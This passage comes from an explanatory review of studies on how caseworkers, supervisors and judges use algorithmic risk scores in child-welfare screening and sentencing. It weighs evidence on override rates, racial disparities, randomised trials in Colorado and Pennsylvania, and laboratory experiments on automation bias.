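The main finding held in the second analysis, but two others didn't. The simulated policy was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second. An apparent rise of about 10 points in the share of children investigated also disappeared. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data don't support a clear conclusion about whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. These changes are a reason for caution about any single figure from administrative records.

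Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it led to about as many investigations as the workers carried out. But in the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of 58 percent of children, while the workers investigated about 47 percent of the Black and white children. Part of the wider gap might therefore come from investigating more families. That can't explain all of it, because the much stricter "mandatory" rule would have covered 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

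In the original data, the workers narrowed the gap in both directions. They closed reports on 22.3 percent of Black children and 17.6 percent of white children whom the score alone would have had investigated. They investigated 13.1 percent of Black children and 19.5 percent of white children whom it would have left alone. (The article prints 29.5 for the last figure, but its own totals imply 19.5.)

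To explain the pattern, the researchers used the July 2021 observations and interviews from the screening office described earlier. Six screeners and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. Black families in the county tend to have more such contact, so correcting for it would narrow the gap even if nobody was thinking about race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was an outcome but not the intention.

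Five screeners did think about race, at least as a source of bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing a report on a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals. The dentist knew the boy had missed years of appointments but hadn't reported him, and the screener believed this was because the boy was white.

These explanations are plausible, but the workers gave them at least three years after the decisions, when the office was using a later version of the tool. The researchers had also shown the workers statistics on the gap before asking how they made fair decisions, which may have encouraged flattering answers. The table shows that the gap under the workers was nearly as small before the tool arrived, so a simpler explanation may be that they mostly kept deciding as they had before.

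### Did the tool itself narrow the gap?

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, credit the tool with narrowing the racial gap in investigations, whereas Cheng and colleagues had credited the workers. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, covering 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

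The comparison with a score-only policy has been dismissed as "purely theoretical" because nobody designed the tool to work without people. That is true, but Cheng and colleagues asked what would happen if the county removed the workers, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues asked what happened when it added the tool. Workers with a tool can have a smaller gap than either the tool or the workers alone.

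Following a score more closely can narrow the racial gap in investigations even when following the score alone would widen it. Suppose that before the tool, staff investigate 70 percent of high-scoring reports about Black children and 60 percent of those about white children. A default to investigate high-scoring reports then raises the rates to 76 and 74 percent, so the gap among these reports falls from 10 points to 2. But if reports about Black children are more likely to score high, investigating every high-scoring report and no others would still produce a large overall gap.

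The actual results were similar. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65 percent. After adopting the tool, the county also closed fewer reports on children who went into care within six months. The rate of such closures fell by 22 percent for reports involving white children and 11 percent for those involving Black children, which suggests that staff had been missing high-risk white children in particular.

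The studies disagree about how much the gap shrank after the tool's introduction. It fell by 3.3 points in one study and by only 0.7 in the corrected table above, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no significant effect on disparities. The studies cover different years, and Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports, while Stapleton and colleagues counted children. The result also depends on the starting point, because the yearly figures show that the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then grew again, although the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

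A before-and-after comparison can also pick up other changes that affected Black and white families differently. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a comparison group of reports that the county must investigate by law. Because the county investigates all of these reports, they could use this check for removals from home but not for decisions to investigate. The gap in removals within three months fell by an estimated 1.7 points, but the estimate was only weakly significant.

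Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. The paper's findings on high-scoring reports are still fairly convincing, because a general trend could explain them only if it affected those reports more than others. The evidence that the tool permanently narrowed the overall gap is weaker.

### Virginia's judges and the low-risk recommendation

Virginia's sentencing records show very uneven use of a tool that has been in place statewide since 2002. The tool covers people convicted of certain drug, theft and fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend prison or jail. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions. If the total is below a cut-off, it recommends an alternative, such as supervised probation, treatment or a shorter stay in jail, but the judge may ignore the recommendation.

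In the year to June 2016, judges gave an alternative sentence to 42 percent of the people the tool classed as low risk and to 23 percent of the others. They therefore departed from the low-risk recommendation more often than they followed it. Judges also differed widely. One gave alternatives to 7 percent of low-risk offenders and another to 85 percent.

These rates don't show how many judges distrusted the tool. In a survey, a strong majority of Virginia judges said they lacked adequate alternatives to prison, and judges' use of alternatives was related to the treatment available locally. A judge who agrees that a man is low risk may still send him to prison because the nearest drug programme is full, and the sentencing data would look the same if she had never read the form. About 1,000 of the 8,443 eligible people had no completed form in the records, yet 40 percent of them got an alternative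 sentence, a rate almost as high as in the low-risk group.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk assessment, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The judges departed from the tool systematically, which suggests that they had aims other than reducing risk. The clearest example, in the paper's 2019 working version, is their leniency towards young defendants, who were at high risk of reoffending. Such a judge may accept the prediction and still think that a 19-year-old deserves another chance. The working version also reports that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, so an override rate from the tool's first year would have been a poor guide to later practice.

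### Three override rates for one rule

Even a simple count of overrides depends on how the data are prepared. Published figures imply that supervisors overrode the "mandatory" default in the first version of Allegheny's tool 21, 34 or 39 percent of the time. The lowest figure comes from Cheng and colleagues, who counted children and used recalculated scores that supervisors hadn't always seen. That figure is probably too low, because the share of children investigated was about 10 percentage points lower in the corrected data.

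The override rate also depends on which disagreements the software lets workers record. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to grade the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. In figures published in 2022, officers kept the program's grade in about 95 percent of cases. But the rules let them raise the grade but not lower it, so an officer who thought a grade was too high couldn't record an override. A new version, VioGén 2, replaced that system in January 2025, and the 95 percent figure shouldn't be applied to it.

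Finally, a yearly rate can combine overrides made for opposite reasons. In *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) analysed 64,870 reports from an unnamed county. The paper is an early draft, and two of its co-authors are from Allegheny County's human services department. Staff departed from the tool's suggestions more often when the workload was high or low. They investigated more low-risk reports in quiet periods and closed more high-risk reports in busy ones.

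A quiet month and a busy month could therefore have the same override rate, even though the decisions put different families at risk. The tool doesn't account for workload, so staff may have been right to adjust for it. Some of these overrides may not be evidence for or against the tool's accuracy. A supervisor who closes a report with a score of 18 because every investigator is busy may fully believe the score, but someone would have to observe the decision, or ask her soon afterwards, to find that out.

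## Experiments in agencies and in the laboratory

A randomised trial can estimate what an office would have decided without its tool, which decision records can't show. If chance alone determines which reports come with a score, families with and without a score should be alike on average. Any later difference between the two groups that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the score.

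A trial measures a tool's effect but doesn't show how the tool produced it. Suppose screeners get a score for 1,000 reports and no score for another 1,000. They investigate 300 in each group, but fewer children in the first group end up in hospital. The score apparently helped, but the trial's figures would be the same whether the screeners deferred to it, reread the files because of it, or were simply reminded to ask about the family's history when they opened the screen showing the score.

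### Hospital visits in a Colorado county

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in an unnamed county, one of Colorado's largest, from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five people read the allegation aloud, looked up the score if they had access, and deliberated until they agreed.

The researchers assigned households to groups at random, and each family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The screen showed no score for families in the control group. Workers could choose whether to look at the scores, but scores appear in the meeting notes for at least 73 percent of the children whose scores were available.

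Access to the score didn't change the share of children the county investigated, which was about 30 percent. To find out how the children fared, the researchers used statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's later decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into a "harm index". In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

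| Outcome | Without access | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per child | 0.17 | −0.03 (21 percent fewer) | 0.068 |
| Visits related to substance abuse or exposure, per child | 0.08 | −0.03 (44 percent fewer) | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index | 1.5 percent | −0.9 percentage points | 0.004 |

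The figure for injuries has attracted the most attention, but it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. A simple count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result than the index (p = 0.10).

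Still, all six measures moved in the same direction. A fault kept workers from seeing the score for 11 percent of the children assigned to it. These children did about as well as the control group, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement. Repeat reports and removals from home did not change significantly, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

### How the score may have helped

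Grimon and Mills argue that teams with the score made better choices about which families to investigate. Children whose reports these teams closed later came to less harm than children whose reports were closed by teams without it. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, and 6 percent when it didn't. The investigators didn't see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them search harder.

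Yet teams with access didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. Many of those children already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. The researchers think the score saved teams some effort in piecing together a family's history and drew their attention to what had changed. The share of reports whose notes contained words such as "new" and "prior" was 4.3 percentage points higher when the score was available. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult reports, such as those whose notes contained "unclear" or a question mark.

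This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The notes are short and uneven, and a change in what someone typed may not reflect a change in what the team discussed. The researchers also acknowledge that seeing any number might have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Suppose that, for every 100 children, the score led teams to investigate 10 they would otherwise have left alone and to skip 10 they would otherwise have investigated, with no harm to those skipped. To lower average harm by 0.05 standard deviations, each of the 10 newly investigated children would have to benefit by half a standard deviation. That is about the gap in harm between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. A benefit that large is possible because a small number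 of children account for much of the harm, but the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

Among children who scored 20 and whom the county didn't investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no access to the score, but only 0.1 above average when they did. If teams had been required to follow the score more closely by investigating every child who scored 20, they might therefore have found many endangered children before the tool arrived, but far fewer once they could use it freely.

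The results on race are less certain. Access to the tool appeared to remove a large gap in investigations between low-scoring Black children and other low-scoring children, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups of children. The researchers traced that result to an error with a statistical command, and the reductions they now report could be due to chance.

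### Why the Douglas County trial found less

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the Douglas County trial and later worked with Eiermann to analyse the recorded meetings. Eiermann and colleagues describe the trial's results as unexpectedly modest. According to Grimon and Mills, who cite a 2022 version of the trial paper, discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the trial couldn't detect effects on children's later outcomes.

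| | The larger Colorado county | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers randomised | Households, for the whole trial | Teams, day by day |
| When teams saw the score | Before deliberating | After a first decision |
| High-scoring reports | No increase in investigations | Perhaps slightly more investigations |
| Harm to children | Fewer signs of it in hospital records | Effects too uncertain to detect |

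Randomising teams makes it harder to follow families over time. If half the teams have the score, a family reported three times has only a one-in-eight chance of never meeting a team with access. Most of the control families who were reported most often would therefore have had a score at some point, which makes any difference in their children's later health harder to detect. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

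The order of steps may matter too, since Douglas County's teams already had a decision to defend when they saw the score. But the two counties differed in their staff, the families they served and the years of their trials, so nobody can attribute the difference in results to the order. A trial that randomised when teams in one office saw the score would test this.

### Supervisors in Northampton County

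Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a third trial with real decision-makers, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors had to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. They received a risk score with the usual records for some cases and only the records for others.

With the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to go into foster care or receive services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment were less common, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

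So the supervisors' decisions moved towards the score, unlike those in the larger Colorado county. A ranking may be more useful to a supervisor deciding how closely to examine a case than to a team deciding whether an allegation justifies a visit. The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than hospital records, because foster care removes a child from the home that people had been reporting, which could reduce reports whether or not placement was best for the child.

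### Two experiments outside the office

Laboratory and survey researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice, which no agency should allow. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some and from a human expert for others.

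If people defer to machines in particular, they should follow the algorithm more often than they follow the expert. The researchers found no evidence of this. Their test is narrower than Skitka's flight simulations, because someone who wrongly follows both makes a mistake but shows no preference for machines.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this tendency to accept advice that fits a stereotype "selective adherence". Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made little difference.

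The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. The Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but these participants differed from the earlier ones in occupation as well as timing, and civil servants who had just read about the scandal might also have guessed the experiment's purpose.

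In online experiments with laypeople, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that a score can change how much weight people give to risk, as well as how large they think the risk is. The experiments simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of reoffending, and plans to release him because he would lose his job in jail. A score then gives the same estimate. If she now detains him, her prediction hasn't changed, but she has given the risk more weight than his job. A tool can therefore improve people's predictions and still change their decisions in ways that no legislature requested.

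### Do laboratory results carry over?

In a typical laboratory experiment, participants see only a few facts, all of which the algorithm has already used. If the algorithm weighs them well, participants can do little to improve its predictions, and most of their changes will be mistakes. A screener also has information that the score leaves out, such as a caller's description of a bruise. Grimon and Mills suggest that excluding the current allegation from the tool may even have helped, because workers knew what information they could add. A laboratory finding that people make an algorithm's predictions worse therefore doesn't show that caseworkers would too.

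Participants also have no supervisor, no queue of reports and no colleagues to argue with. These differences can make agency workers more or less likely than participants to follow a score. Colleagues can talk a worker out of following a bad score, while a manager who counts overrides can pressure her into following it.

Field studies give some support to the laboratory finding that people often reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants rejected correct advice in almost half the relevant rounds. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in only 9 percent of trials, and West Point cadets in 3.9 percent. Douglas County's teams likewise found reasons to dismiss most of the scores they disagreed with. In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline public workers and found that most combined the tool with their own judgment, some avoided it, and few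 deferred to it. Interviews may understate deference, though, as they did for the Allegheny screener who claimed that the score had never changed a recommendation.

The low rate at which participants followed wrong advice is weak evidence of how workers behave in offices that discourage disagreement. In such offices, some Polish counsellors and Allegheny screeners knowingly went along with results they doubted. An experiment without managers or paperwork can't produce this kind of deference, because participants have no reason to hide their disagreement.

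Evidence on selective adherence is mixed. Kentucky's judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, a pattern much like that among the Dutch citizens. But in the larger Colorado county, access to the score seems to have reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, which suggests that teams accepted low scores for them too. The trial included few Black children, so this is weak evidence against selective adherence.

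As for Green and Chen's finding, teams in that county didn't investigate more families when they had a score, so there is no sign that the score made them more cautious overall. Northampton's supervisors did intervene more with high-scoring children. They might have given more weight to risk, or they might have learned which children faced the most risk. The trial's results fit either explanation.

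Most experiments also end before participants can get used to the tool. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) examined a county in the western United States where software could display scores in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that the tool modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families at first, but that this effect faded even as staff consulted the score more often. The finding calls for caution because the two sessions handled somewhat different reports and Vaithianathan's research centre develops such tools. Haim and Vaithianathan also say they compare changes in the morning with changes in the afternoon, but later say that unreliable timestamps made that design impossible.

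In Grimon and Mills's trial, the benefits were similar for children first reported in each of the first three quarters of the period but disappeared for those first reported in the last quarter. The researchers could follow this last group only briefly, so there may have been too few hospital visits to detect a benefit even if the score was still helping.
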